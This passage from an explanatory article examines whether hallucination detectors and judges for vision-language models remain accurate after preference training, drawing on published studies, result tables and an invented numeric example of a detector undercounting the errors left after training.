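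The probe might do worse on the trained model's captions. In the text-only study, all the probes scored lower on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller model has not learned and so has trouble classifying as correct. A starting model and its trained version are the same size, so this problem should be mild. But because the trained model was developed from the starting model, both may misperceive the same object, which the probe would then classify as correct. Nobody seems to have tested either the probe or the starting model's confidence on a trained model's own captions.

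In the text-only study, the source of a probe's training text mattered little. Training a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on Llama-3.1-8B's answers instead of Mistral's own changed its performance by at most 2 points. If VLMs behave the same way, developers could train a new probe on the preference-trained model using the starting model's captions, which contain more errors and may already have labels.

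### A judge that scored both versions of a model

An early study, *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024), comes closest to directly testing a judge. It introduced the M-HalDetect dataset, for which InstructBLIP wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs. Ten annotators marked passages as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective interpretation), with "unsure" as a last resort.

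They then turned a copy of InstructBLIP into a judge by replacing its output layer with a classifier. It was right 79% of the time when it only had to label sentences as accurate or inaccurate. For the experiments, they used a version with a third category for analysis, because the simpler judge gave very high scores to subjective interpretation.

The judge's score for a description is the average over its sentences of

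−log(probability that the sentence contains no hallucination)

so lower is better. A sentence with a 90% probability of being clean contributes 0.11, and one with a 20% probability contributes 1.61.

Gunjal and colleagues used the judge for best-of-*n* selection, in which the VLM generates *n* descriptions and the judge selects the one with the best score. This leaves the VLM unchanged. They also trained InstructBLIP directly on the annotations, without the judge, using a form of DPO that works on passages instead of pairs of answers. It makes accurate passages more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, relative to the starting model.

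People then checked descriptions of 50 new images. The error rate in the table is the share of words in inaccurate passages, excluding passages of analysis. Relative reductions are in brackets.

| Model and method | Judge's score | Words in error, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, best of 16 | 0.97 → 0.36 (63%) | 29% → 18% (38%) |
| InstructBLIP, best of 64 | 0.97 → 0.26 (73%) | 29% → 13% (55%) |
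| InstructBLIP, passage-level DPO | 0.97 → 0.48 (51%) | 29% → 17% (41%) |
| LLaVA, best of 16 | 0.38 → 0.16 (58%) | 19.5% → 16.6% (15%) |
| mPLUG-Owl, best of 16 | 1.26 → 0.60 (53%) | 52.4% → 29.3% (44%) |

The abstract gives a 57% reduction for mPLUG-Owl, another early VLM, but the detailed results imply 44%. The 55% reduction for InstructBLIP comes from choosing among 64 descriptions, while the other two models had only 16. With 16 for all three, the judge helped mPLUG-Owl slightly more than InstructBLIP, whose errors it was trained on. It helped LLaVA much less, perhaps because LLaVA already made fewer errors. LLaVA's fall of 3 points could also be due to chance, since the test used only 50 images.

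The judge scored InstructBLIP before and after preference training, and people checked both. There is no sign that DPO made the judge too lenient, and if anything, the judge underrated the trained model. People found the DPO-trained model's descriptions about as accurate as the best of 16 (83% and 82% of words), but the judge scored them worse (0.48 against 0.36, where lower is better).

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The comparison uses average scores, which a judge can get right while flagging the wrong sentences. The paper doesn't report the judge's AUROC on the DPO-trained model's descriptions. The DPO training was also mild by later standards and removed less than half of the errors.

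Selection distorted the judge's scores more. LLaVA's selected descriptions got the lowest, and therefore best, score in the study, 0.16, but people found errors in 16.6% of their words. InstructBLIP's best of 64 scored 0.26, yet people found errors in only 13% of the words. The judge's scores and the human error rates are on different scales, so they need not fall by the same percentage, but a reliable judge would have ranked the two sets correctly. Choosing the best-scoring descriptions also favours those whose errors the judge missed, so their scores understate their errors.

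On HalDec-Bench, most newer judges did worse on sentences from the most capable VLMs, although the VLMs compared were unrelated models rather than successive versions of one model.

### When the detector also chooses the training data

Some developers use a detector to build preference pairs. If they also used it to evaluate the trained model, any errors it misses would go unpenalised in training and uncounted in the evaluation.

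In this invented example, 50 of every 100 answers contain an error before training. The detector catches 40 of them and never flags a correct answer. Training then removes 30 of the 40 errors the detector catches and none of the 10 it misses.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the detector catches | 40 | 10 |
| Errors it misses | 10 | 10 |
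| Share of errors caught | 80% | 50% |

The error rate measured by the detector fell by 75%, from 40% to 10%, while the true rate fell by 60%, from 50% to 20%. Correcting for missed errors with the detector's old catch rate of 80% would give a final rate of 12.5% (10% ÷ 0.8), which is too low because the detector catches only 50% of errors after training.

This outcome isn't inevitable, because a model that learns to leave out doubtful objects may also avoid errors that the detector would have missed. If training removed detected and missed errors at the same rate, the percentage fall measured with the detector would be correct.

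The problem can arise even when the detector does not choose the pairs. In the text-only study *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a detector and a small language model were both trained on the same dataset, HaluEval. The detector classified 85.5% of the model's answers as hallucinated before DPO and 37.7% after. The paper calls this a "co-evaluation" rather than a fully held-out test. If HaluEval's correct answers differ in style from its hallucinated ones, the model could have learned to imitate the style that the detector rewards, and the figures alone cannot rule this out.

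VLM researchers have mostly avoided this problem by testing on separate benchmarks. In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-7B as a hallucination classifier on 8,400 answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3. The classifier sees the image, the question, a correct answer and the VLM's answer. In the main training round, the VLM wrote five answers to each question. The answer with the lowest hallucination probability, according to the classifier, became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. The researchers dropped any question whose five answers all had probabilities above 50% or all had probabilities below it.

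On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this training lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 55.0% to 12.3%, and the AMBER rate from 34.7% to 13.6%. Neither benchmark uses the classifier for scoring, so the improvement is not limited to the classifier's own scores. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a detection reward to build its pairs and tests the result on separate benchmarks.

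Yu, Xu and colleagues also provide some evidence that errors in preferred answers do harm. When they kept the questions they normally drop, the preferred answers included some that the classifier had flagged. The trained model then hallucinated in 65% of its MMHal-Bench answers, compared with 34% when they dropped those questions and 61% for the starting model. The benchmark has only 96 questions, and flagged answers may not be the whole cause, because the extra training questions also included some for which all five answers seemed clean. But if a flagged error in a preferred answer teaches the VLM to hallucinate, an error that the classifier overlooks should do the same.

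Separate benchmarks measure the VLM, so they don't show whether the classifier still detects the VLM's remaining errors. Researchers could test this by having people label a sample of the VLM's answers before training and after each round, then computing the classifier's AUROC on each sample. A falling AUROC would mean that the classifier could not detect a growing share of the remaining errors, and that further rounds with the same classifier would do little to remove them.
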